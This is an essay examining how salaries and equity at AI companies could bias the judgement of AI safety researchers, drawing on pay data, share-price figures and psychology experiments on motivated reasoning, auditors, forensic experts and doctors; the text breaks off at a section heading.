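# Financial incentives and motivated reasoning among AI safety researchers who take industry jobs, and how to guard against them

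## What does a safety researcher gain by joining an AI company?

An AI company is a firm that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ safety researchers, whose job is to find or reduce the dangers of AI systems, and capabilities researchers, who make the systems more able. Many safety researchers entered the field because they feared that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and some of them now earn a large salary from, and own shares in, a company that builds it.

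That puts them in a conflict of interest, because their personal gain depends on judgements they are supposed to make impartially. A safety researcher may have to judge whether a model is fit to release, whether the employer has kept a promise, or whether the employer should be building such models at all, and the researcher's wealth rises with the employer's success. The conflict exists even if the researcher's judgement isn't biased. The fear is that motivated reasoning will bias it, which means the researcher will weigh evidence to favour the conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

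The strength of the conflict of interest depends partly on how much money the researcher stands to gain, which varies a good deal between employers.

### Salaries

At two of the three companies, a safety researcher's salary can reach half a million dollars. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advertisement for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), lists that figure as the top of its range. So do OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. Anthropic earlier advertised the same alignment post at no more than $340,000.

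Google DeepMind seems to pay lower salaries, judging by two American job listings that job boards have copied. One is *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most mental work. The other, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, is a more senior job on the company's Gemini models. Both jobs carry a yearly bonus. With its target bonus, the senior job would pay between about $328,000 and $456,000 a year.

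Outside the companies, pay ranges from roughly the same level to a small fraction of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers up to $503,000 in its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listing, and its careers page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Other nonprofits may well pay less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests advanced models, makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000 and pays a further 28.97% of base salary into a pension. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a rough guide to academic pay, since its research associates do work much like that of university postdocs.

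With pounds converted at about $1.33, the advertised pay compares like this:

| Employer and post | Cash pay per year | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000–$500,000, plus bonus for eligible staff | Yes |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | $174,000–$253,000, plus 15% bonus target | Yes |
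| Google DeepMind, senior staff | $262,000–$365,000, plus 25% bonus target | Yes |
| METR, evaluations | $286,000–$503,000 | None advertised |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$193,000), plus pension | None |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 (about $61,000–$69,000) | None |

A researcher who moves from METR to Anthropic may therefore gain almost nothing in salary, while one who moves from the Turing Institute would at least quintuple theirs, though some of the increase would go on San Francisco rent. The salary ranges are wide, and the same person might not land at the same point in each.

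### Shares

As a nonprofit, METR cannot match the equity (shares in the employer, or rights to shares) that AI companies offer. In an undated hiring post, METR described its pay as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity", but equity accounts for most of the difference in pay between METR and AI companies.

The companies' job advertisements don't state the size of share grants, but at Anthropic stock accounts for more of the spending on staff than salaries do. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion on staff in one quarter of 2026, about $1.1 billion of it in stock. That is roughly $208,000 in stock for each of some 5,300 employees, compared with $115,000 for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes combined. These are accounting costs averaged over the whole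 workforce, so they are a poor guide to what any one safety researcher receives.

One of the two usual forms of equity is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the employer grants it. Options can make early employees very rich. Those Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average purchase price of $1.30, according to *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in VCCircle. An option at that price was worth $81.70 on paper when the company listed its shares at $83. By the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion. How that sum divides among individuals is unknown, and the available estimates come from outside firms' models, which Reuters could not verify. The date of joining seems to matter more than rank. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told Reuters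 that a junior employee who joined early should do better than a senior one who joined just before the listing.

The other form is the restricted stock unit, a promise to give the employee a free share once they have met certain conditions, mainly staying for a set time. At Anthropic, most stock units vest, meaning they become the employee's own, over four years of service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Someone who resigns normally loses any equity that has not vested. Anthropic planned to start recording the cost of these units only in the quarter of its listing, so the $1.1 billion above presumably excludes them and understates what staff were earning in stock.

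Until November 2026, Anthropic's shares had no public price, and staff who wanted to sell theirs depended largely on sales the company arranged. In one such sale in April, shares sold for $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the general public) at $83 a share, more than three times the April price, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion.

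Anthropic's share price swung widely in the first weeks of trading. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the first three closing prices as $97.17, $88.91 and $87.64. The shares dropped below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. By 3 December they had recovered to close at $121.04, according to a CNBC figure cited in UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) gives a close of $126.00 on 4 December. It is an article on a German stock-tip site, but the 4.1% rise it reports for that day fits CNBC's figure for the day before.

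A researcher whose grant was worth $500,000 at the listing price would hold about 6,020 shares. Each $1 change in the share price would change the grant's value by $6,020, and a 20% fall, to $66.40, would cost her $100,000. The real swings were bigger. Her grant would have been worth about $445,000 at the low point of 25 November and about $759,000 at the close nine days later, a difference of more than the lowest salary in OpenAI's alignment advertisement.

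If the grant also vests evenly over four years and she resigns after one, she keeps about 1,505 shares and forfeits about 4,515. The forfeited shares are worth $375,000 at $83 each and $569,000 at $126, so leaving costs her more when the share price is higher.

Even vested shares may be impossible to sell. A lock-up bars staff from selling most of their shares for a period after a stock-market listing, so that insiders don't all sell at once and sink the price. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders, until 17 May 2027 at the latest, and up to 365 days for its seven founders. It ends in stages. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results. The biggest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes with the results for the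 first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, whichever is sooner, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

Mint reported that after the two early windows, staff must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They must wait at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and many must wait at least 60. Companies normally impose this only on senior executives. It makes insider trading harder, but it also prevents employees who lose faith in the company from selling immediately. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, many employees cannot sell or even give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Both this restriction and Anthropic's practice of adding its own shares to staff donations matter to employees who plan to donate the money.

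Equity works a little differently at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026, so its staff hold equity with no daily market price. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades, so a safety researcher there can sell vested shares far more easily. One delayed model would probably also move the share price less, because Alphabet's profits come largely from advertising.

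A researcher's surplus pay is what the company pays her, including equity, minus her baseline, which is the pay in the job she would otherwise take, with both counted after tax. For simplicity, the examples here ignore tax and use the middle of each advertised range. Anthropic pays $425,000 in salary, and a hypothetical $500,000 equity grant over four years adds $125,000 a year at the listing price. If the alternative is METR at about $395,000, the surplus is $155,000 a year, and four-fifths of it is equity. If the alternative is the UK AI Security Institute at about $140,000, the surplus is $410,000 a year, and most of it is salary. With the shares at $126, each surplus grows by about $65,000. The pattern should hold for other grant sizes. The surplus is mostly equity for a researcher with a well-paid alternative, while one with a modest alternative would also gain enough salary to change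 her standard of living.

### Gains that are not money

One benefit besides pay is access to models and computing power. Alignment researchers at Anthropic assess models before release, when hardly anyone outside the company can use them. They also run experiments that involve training language models, which takes more computing power than most university groups can afford.

Safety researchers who join a company can also influence what it does. The same advertisement lists experiments that feed into Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards a model needs as it grows more capable. OpenAI's agent safety team puts its methods directly into large training runs. An academic with the same idea would have to publish it and hope that a company adopted it.

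Standing among peers is harder to document. Company researchers write papers and give talks about the models the rest of the field wants to understand, which is enough to get them attention. The companies also hire selectively, so a job there is a credential. A researcher can value the attention and the credential without thinking about pay.

It is easier than it used to be for safety researchers to get inside access without joining an AI company. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes how the nonprofit has begun to place its own researchers inside AI companies, where they investigate incidents and test the systems that monitor AI agents. These researchers see some of what employees see without owning shares in the company. However, they depend on the company to keep letting them in, and they have no vote on what it builds.

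### The case for joining and the case against

Researchers usually say they join because the most dangerous systems will exist inside these companies first, so some of the people who know how to study them should be there too. They add that somebody will fill the job anyway, and it should be a person who takes the danger seriously. Anthropic recruits with a version of this argument, telling applicants that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science". An employer would say this whether or not it were true, but the argument has some merit. A technique for catching deception in a small public model may fail on a far more capable one, and only people with access to the more capable model can find out. The argument is much weaker for research that does not need the newest models, which includes most theoretical work and much policy work.

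Critics' main objection is that safety work inside a company helps it build and sell the systems that worry the researcher. Job descriptions give this some support. OpenAI wants its agent safety team to make severe accidents less likely while preserving the agents' ability to act on their own, and it expects the team to collaborate closely with capabilities staff. An AI agent that never deletes a customer's files by mistake is both safer and a better product. A respected safety team may also reassure regulators, customers and recruits, some of whom would otherwise have kept their distance. The effect of joining depends largely on what the company would do without the researcher. Joining makes the world a little safer if the company would otherwise go ahead at the same speed with someone less careful in the post, but less safe if a shortage of good safety staff would have slowed the company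 down or reduced public trust in it.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a particular employee, and outsiders see little of what its safety staff achieve. A researcher deciding whether to accept an offer therefore has to rely on judgement. But accepting may be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year to her, and it would let her work on the most interesting models in the world. These incentives could make it hard for her to see that the job is the wrong choice, if it is.

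## How can money bend an honest person's judgement?

A researcher with an offer from an AI company may come to believe whatever makes accepting it look right, and then report that belief honestly. The best-known account of how this happens is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which draws on dozens of psychology experiments.

Kunda argued that people cannot believe something merely because they want to. When they hope for a particular conclusion, they look for reasons that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find enough. This search makes them feel objective, but their hopes influence which reasons come to mind. With different hopes, they might have made an equally good case for the opposite view.

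Wanting to be accurate, by contrast, generally makes people think harder and use the methods they consider most appropriate. The researcher probably wants to know whether joining would do good and also hopes that it would. Her wish to be accurate doesn't necessarily cancel the bias. Kunda suspected that it could even make the bias worse, because a person who thinks harder can find more justifications for what she wants to believe. No experiment at the time had seriously tested this.

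### From a wish to a belief

The bias can start with the question. A researcher who hopes to join a company will naturally ask "Would I do good there?" and might never ask "Would I do harm there?" This matters because people who test an idea tend to look for things that fit it. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people read a detailed account of someone's behaviour. Days later, some judged whether this person would suit a job for an extravert, and others judged the person's fit for an introvert's job. Each group remembered more facts that fitted the job they were asked about, and rated the person as more suitable for it than the other group did. They had nothing to gain from either answer. A motive could therefore bias someone's answer just by affecting which question they ask, and Kunda thought it possible that motives do nothing more than this.

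She then has to gather evidence, much of it from memory. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think the same of extraversion. Those who came to favour introversion recalled more times they had been introverted, and in a companion study, people led to favour introversion recalled such times faster. Similarly, a researcher who hopes to join a company might remember the time it delayed a risky model more readily than the time it broke a promise.

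People also test unwelcome evidence more strictly. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, caffeine consumption made no such difference, which suggests that the women's doubts came from what they stood to lose. In a later experiment, people with a reason to dislike a study's conclusion about caffeine listed fewer strengths in its methods, though they could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones. Similarly, a researcher might demand hard data for the claim that safety staff help a company move faster, yet accept on little more than intuition that somebody worse would take her place.

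Finally, she has to decide when to stop looking for arguments and advice. Nobody can examine every argument, and people commonly stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. An answer she likes may seem good enough sooner. Suppose the considerations are evenly balanced, so that any well-informed friend is as likely to advise joining as declining. If she asks up to three friends and stops at the first who favours joining, she has a 7 in 8 chance of ending with advice to join, compared with 1 in 2 if she asks only one, even though she and her friends are all honest. She can also search for longer when the evidence is unwelcome. Kunda suggested that people may ask whether the method was faulty, then whether the researcher was incompetent, then whether the results were weak, until they have a reason to dismiss the finding.

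Motivated reasoning has more effect on vague questions. People are more likely to think themselves above average on traits with many possible meanings, such as sensitivity, and less likely to do so when an experimenter gives them a precise definition. They also need some information to support the conclusion they want. In several experiments, people who expected to date or meet a stranger came to like the stranger more, but this did not happen in one where they knew little beyond the stranger's tastes in food and colours. A decision about joining an AI company depends mostly on vague questions, such as whether the company is "responsible" and whether joining it would do more good than harm. These leave a great deal of room for bias, while a question such as whether the company published a promised safety report on time leaves little.

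Kunda admitted that her case for this mechanism was not "ironclad". Many of the experiments she reviewed compared people who may have held different beliefs from the start. For instance, smokers who doubt a report on smoking may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists three open questions about motivated reasoning. There is better evidence that wishes affect conclusions than there is for how they do it, because some experimenters have assigned the wishes at random.

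### Experiments that assign people a side

Safety researchers at AI companies may think well of their employer because working there changed their minds, or because they already did when they applied. An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to employers.

Bargaining is the simplest case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that the pair ran with co-authors on what people consider a fair settlement. One set used a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. People who played the plaintiff expected a larger court award than people who played the defendant, and each side's idea of a fair settlement favoured its own interest. This bias made the two sides less likely to reach a deal. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which matches Kunda's account of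 how people treat unwelcome evidence.

The failed negotiations fit sincere belief somewhat better than bluffing, because failure usually hurts both sides and someone who was only bluffing could give way at the end. Some of the gap could still be tactical, since bargainers have a reason to bluff. Babcock and Loewenstein also report the same bias outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky later assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side or the other in a simulated injury case. They describe it as established that lawyers and law students who take on a client tend, on average, to judge fairness in a self-serving way.

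Forensic experts resemble safety researchers more closely, because they have professional training and owe the court an impartial opinion. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous on two established risk scales.

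In real trials, lawyers can pick experts who already lean their way, but here the experimenters assigned the sides. Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes the recruits as experienced practitioners who attended a two-day workshop on the tests before scoring the cases. Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two scales, as one would expect if vague questions leave the most room for bias. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises later research suggesting that poor evidence may also make the bias more likely.

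Auditors have a similar duty towards investors. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five accounting problems for which the rules gave no clear solution. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

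The two groups differed by eight percentage points, though only a few lines of text about an imaginary client separated them. With a p-value of .037, the result would be fragile if it stood alone. But the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. They also had no real client to lose, whereas auditors at work want to keep their clients and safety researchers want to keep their jobs.

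### Do people believe their own biased judgements?

The forensic experts and the auditors might have known they were favouring the side that hired them. Their answers alone cannot rule out dishonesty, because nobody rewarded them for giving a different answer in private.

Moore and colleagues studied this problem with 112 people, average age 24, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave a public report on the value of a company being sold, then a private estimate that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure. Even with this reward for accuracy, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers, a gap of more than one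 standard deviation.

The researchers repeated the design with another 112 people and paid every adviser the same fixed fee. The private estimates averaged $16.5 million on the seller's side and $11.3 million on the buyer's, again about one standard deviation apart. Since the advisers lost money by being wrong, they probably believed much of what they wrote. They also underestimated how much their role had influenced them. But the reward was only $3, and Moore and colleagues concede that some advisers may have repeated their public figure to seem consistent.

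The experiments are less helpful on whether money caused the bias. In the first of these two studies, some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more when their buyer or seller got a better price, and some depended on their client for a further payment of up to $10. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates, and being on someone's side was enough to bias them. This counts against the view that pay is the main source of bias, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect because it had only 56 advisers in six groups, or about nine in each. Moore and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who take a side for money can attribute their choice to the pay and so feel less need to change their beliefs.

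*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that money can change beliefs. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it after evaluating them privately. More than 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, according to Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*.

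Timing separates self-deception from lying. Bias among advisers who learn about a commission late could be ordinary dishonesty. But an adviser willing to lie can do so whenever she learns about the commission, so any extra bias from learning early must arise while she is evaluating the investments. Gneezy and colleagues found that learning early changed what advisers believed about the investments and which they preferred. The bias persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification for the advice that paid them, and it vanished when the experimenters removed every justification. This is very close to what Kunda's theory predicts.

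Safety researchers are nearly always like the advisers who learned of their incentive early. AI companies advertise their salaries, and newspapers report what their shares are worth, so a candidate can hardly avoid knowing roughly what a company would pay her before she evaluates it.

Laboratory payments are tiny, but there is some evidence from people with much more to lose. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied the home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in securitised finance, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into investments that banks can sell. They looked at 2004 to 2006, shortly before American house prices collapsed. If these managers had privately expected a collapse, they would presumably have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in buying more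 property. In a preliminary draft from 2012, Cheng and colleagues also found that real estate lawyers fared better in their own housing deals than the managers did in theirs, so it was possible for well-informed people to do better.

The managers seem to have believed in the market that was making them money. That is evidence against the theory that they knowingly sold bad investments, but it doesn't show that their pay caused the belief. Optimists may have been more eager to enter the business, or everyone in it may have trusted the same bad forecasts. Checking whether AI researchers keep their shares wouldn't test their beliefs about safety in the same way, because a company can be both dangerous and a good investment.

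### How small biases multiply

Judging whether to join a company involves several uncertain estimates, and a small bias in each can add up to a large one. Suppose a researcher thinks her work there will matter only if four things are true. The company must build one of the most important AI systems (she thinks a fair estimate is 50%), her research must produce a technique that works (30%), the company must adopt it (40%), and nobody else would have achieved the same without her (25%). If each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold, she can multiply them:

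0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%

Now suppose that she wants the job and shades each estimate upward by a fifth, to 60%, 36%, 48% and 30%:

0.60 × 0.36 × 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.031, or 3.1%

Each of the researcher's four estimates is 20% too high, so multiplying them gives a result roughly double what it should be (1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07). A friend who checked the estimates one by one would probably not object to any of them. But if a job at a nonprofit offered a 2% chance of doing as much good, the bias would have reversed her decision.

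Ordinary mistakes do less damage because they tend to cancel out. If two of her estimates were a fifth too high and two a fifth too low, the product would be only about 8% too low. Motivated errors compound because they all favour the same job. If she also shaded the four estimates for the nonprofit job down by a fifth, their product would fall to 41% of its proper value, and the company would look about five times better relative to the nonprofit than it should.

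A similar problem arises when she subtracts the harm of joining from the good. If joining would do 8 units of good and 10 of harm, it would make the world worse by 2 units. But if she overestimates the good by a fifth and underestimates the harm by a fifth, joining appears to make the world better by 1.6 units.

The example's bias of a fifth is close to what Moore and colleagues found in the experiment where every adviser received the same fee. On average, advisers on the seller's side privately estimated the company's value at 18% above the professors' figure, and those on the buyer's side at 20% below it. In the experiment that varied pay, the estimates were 26% above and 30% below. How people value a company in a laboratory is only a loose guide to how someone values her own career. The example also assumes that she skews every estimate, which she may not do. Replacing the four estimates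 with one overall guess wouldn't solve the problem, because the guess could be just as biased and her friend would have less to check.

### Do these findings apply to AI safety?

The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments were working for around ten dollars, while a safety researcher who takes an industry job may gain several hundred thousand dollars a year. The larger sum should make her want the job more, but it is also harder to overlook, and she may distrust her own enthusiasm because of it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger, so we shouldn't assume that bias grows in proportion to the money.

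Professionals also have reasons to be accurate that the participants lacked. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiments risked punishment for fraud. An auditor can face prosecution, and a safety researcher can lose her reputation and may also sincerely fear what a badly judged AI system could do. Moore and colleagues doubt that such pressures offset the incentives for bias, because the rewards for bias tend to be immediate and the penalties distant and uncertain. This is largely true at an AI company, where shares vest on a fixed schedule and colleagues are pleased straight away when a model passes its safety review. If the review was wrong, the harm may come years later and fall mostly on strangers.

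Slow feedback probably makes this bias worse. In Kunda's account, evidence stops people from believing whatever they like, and on the largest questions about AI there may be no decisive evidence for years. The managers in securitised finance learned within a few years that they had been wrong about house prices. A researcher who believes that her presence makes a catastrophe less likely may never find out whether she is right, because there may well be no catastrophe even if she is wrong. Some safety questions do get quick answers. For example, a team can plant a flaw in a model and find out within days whether its detection method works. Bias is probably much weaker on such questions than in judgements about whether the company as a whole is doing good.

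Professional norms might not protect researchers, because a rule against being influenced does little for someone who sincerely thinks she isn't. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the professional body for American accountants admits that auditors come under pressure but maintains that they can be independent enough for the public to rely on their work. The courts have assumed much the same. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) are more pessimistic in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often do not realise how compromised they are.

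The experiments suggest that professional norms help, but only a little. The auditors rejected the proposed accounts nearly three-quarters of the time, even though real auditors approve the vast majority. Professional pride and the recent scandal may partly explain their caution, but the researchers had also designed the accounts to stretch the rules. This caution did not remove the difference between the two groups. The forensic experts leaned towards their supposed employer even though their ethical codes required objectivity. Scientific training is not a reliable protection either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan points to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusions.

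AI safety is a young field with no equivalent of an auditor's licence, so its norms are mostly informal. Many of its researchers argue in public and put numbers on their beliefs, which gives critics something specific to dispute. But critics may not spot a bias when each number looks reasonable, as the four estimates in the example above did.

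## Why is “I don't care about the money” weak evidence?

When Jay Bailey was applying for AI safety jobs, he thought that pay influenced him less than it influences most people. He already had enough money and lived well below his means. But he suspected that most safety researchers who join AI companies think the same about themselves, so he took a precaution he didn't believe he needed. He made a surplus pledge, promising himself and several people close to him that if he joined an AI company's safety team, he would donate everything he earned beyond what a less lucrative job would have paid.

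One of the jobs Bailey had applied for was at Google DeepMind. Almost as soon as he made the promise, he felt much less interested in that job, although he had no offer yet and no salary figure in mind. He had not noticed the pull of the money before, and he says he still can't detect it by examining his thoughts about the job, only by comparing how the job felt with and without the extra pay. Bailey had posted this account online by 21 April 2026. By then he expected to join Australia's new AI safety institute and was waiting for a security clearance.

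Bailey now thinks anyone who considers joining an AI company to reduce the risk of human extinction should make the same promise. He has also given people permission to ask him whether he is keeping his, even in front of others. He accepts that some people really are indifferent to money, but he doesn't think feeling indifferent is a reliable sign of being unaffected.

Bailey limits this advice to AI companies and similar cases. He would normally advise against giving away everything above a threshold, because it removes the incentive to earn more. He compares joining an AI company to leaving an animal advocacy group to lobby for better practices inside a meat producer that pays three times as much. That might be the best move for animals, but the person making it should be very suspicious of the argument for it, because the move also makes them richer.

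The Google DeepMind job left plenty of room for such an argument. Bailey worried that his work there might advance capabilities more than safety or mostly protect the company's reputation, or that he would come to think the problem was easier than it is. He also had to show that he would do more good there than in his next-best job. He found this so hard to calculate that he could easily have followed the money and status, as long as the job offered some plausible way to help.

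### What can one person's experience show?

Bailey's comparison is better evidence than ordinary introspection. The promise changed how much money he would keep but not the work, the colleagues or the prestige, so his loss of interest probably had something to do with the money. He also lost interest too quickly to have learned much new about the job. But he was thinking about bias at the time, which may have primed him to notice one.

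One reader suggested that Bailey was instead reacting to the thought of making enormous donations. People tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount (loss aversion), and a large donation can feel like a loss. Bailey could check this by imagining that Google DeepMind paid no more than his alternative. He would keep the same income as under the promise but have nothing to give away. If he found that version of the job more appealing, the donations would explain at least part of his reaction. Even so, money would have affected his feelings about the job more than he expected.

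Bailey's account doesn't show that money distorted his judgement, because someone can be attracted by a salary and still estimate correctly how much good a job would do. He compared how appealing the job felt, but doesn't report separately estimating its benefits before and after the promise. In Kunda's theory, motivated reasoning starts with a wish for a particular conclusion, so his having such a wish makes bias more likely but doesn't prove it.

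It is also a single case, and people who make such a promise and feel no different have less reason to post about it. In a proper experiment, researchers would choose half the applicants at random to make a surplus pledge, then ask every applicant how much good their work at an AI company would do. If the pledgers gave lower estimates, pay would probably be biasing the others.

### The bias blind spot

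Psychologists have found that people readily see bias in others and miss it in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly each one affected them and the average American. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. One of the eight biases was people's tendency to let self-interest influence their judgements about the greater good, which is very close to the worry about safety researchers.

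Stanford students might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated their own susceptibility to bias at 5.05 on average and their classmates' at 5.85, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. For four of the eight biases, including the one about self-interest, the difference was no longer significant on its own. People may be a little more modest about self-interest bias when they compare themselves with their peers.

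The students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastinate, fear public speaking or underestimate how long a task will take. People notice these failings at the time, or soon afterwards when they miss a deadline. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought themselves less prone than others to biases that are hard to notice, but equally prone to those that are easy to notice. Vanity may explain some of this, because the biases that were hard to notice were mostly also the more embarrassing ones.

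Telling people about a bias doesn't necessarily help them see it in themselves. When Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to rate their own character, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves. But if about half of the 91 really were better than average, more than 30 of the 79 must have been wrong.

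In a final study, 20 pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid than their partner did. On average, these 30 students thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced their own opinion (3.57). They did admit to some influence, so the blind spot is partial. The difference was not statistically significant when the students were asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead.

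In a later review, Pronin (2006) attributes the blind spot partly to people's heavy reliance on introspection. A safety researcher who examines her own thinking will find the arguments that persuaded her. If Kunda is right, she won't find the hope that made her think of them, so her reasoning will look the same to her whether or not money influenced it. She can't see what other people are thinking, so she judges them by what they do and what they stand to gain.

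Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and thinking style tended to have larger blind spots. Those scores were generally unrelated to performance on tests of the biases themselves, and people who claimed to be less biased than others didn't generally do better on the tests either. This is only indirect evidence about money, because the tests covered biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Still, it gives no reason to trust a safety researcher's self-assessment more because she is intelligent.

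### Doctors and drug companies

Doctors who accept gifts from drug companies are in a similar position to safety researchers, because they have to decide what is best for somebody else. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues surveyed 117 trainee doctors at one university hospital programme, and 105 responded. Of these, 61% said that drug companies' promotions and contacts did not influence what they prescribed, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors.

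Any one trainee could hold both beliefs without contradiction, since she might be an exception. But if 61% were right about themselves, most trainees were unaffected, and the group was far too pessimistic about other doctors. The survey doesn't show which belief was wrong because it didn't measure prescribing. It does show that the trainees' principles were a poor predictor of their conduct. All 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had accepted such lunches, and all 18 who objected to free pens had accepted pens. More than two-thirds of the trainees thought it appropriate for a medical institution to have rules about contact with the industry.

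*The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) tracked the use of two hospital drugs before and after drug companies paid for doctors to attend symposia at sunny holiday resorts. The pharmacy records covered 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of the first drug rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the second rose from 34 to 87. These changes differed significantly from the national pattern at large hospitals over the same period. Most of the doctors who attended had believed such a trip would not change what they prescribed.

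The doctors may have had good reasons to change. They might have learned something useful at the symposium, or already planned to use the drug more. Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* raises the second objection to this kind of research in general, since doctors who attend sales events are not a random sample. A review of earlier studies, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, also links sponsored travel to higher prescribing of the sponsor's drug, but this link is open to the same objection.

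*Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) avoids much of this problem by following the same doctor and the same drug over time. The study matched a federal database of payments from 2013 to 2015 to prescriptions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Doctors prescribed more of a drug in the months just after its maker paid them. A long-standing preference for the drug can't explain that increase. The doctors may still have believed that the drug was best for their patients, so the study is better evidence that payments change behaviour than that they bias beliefs.

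### An Anthropic employee's defence

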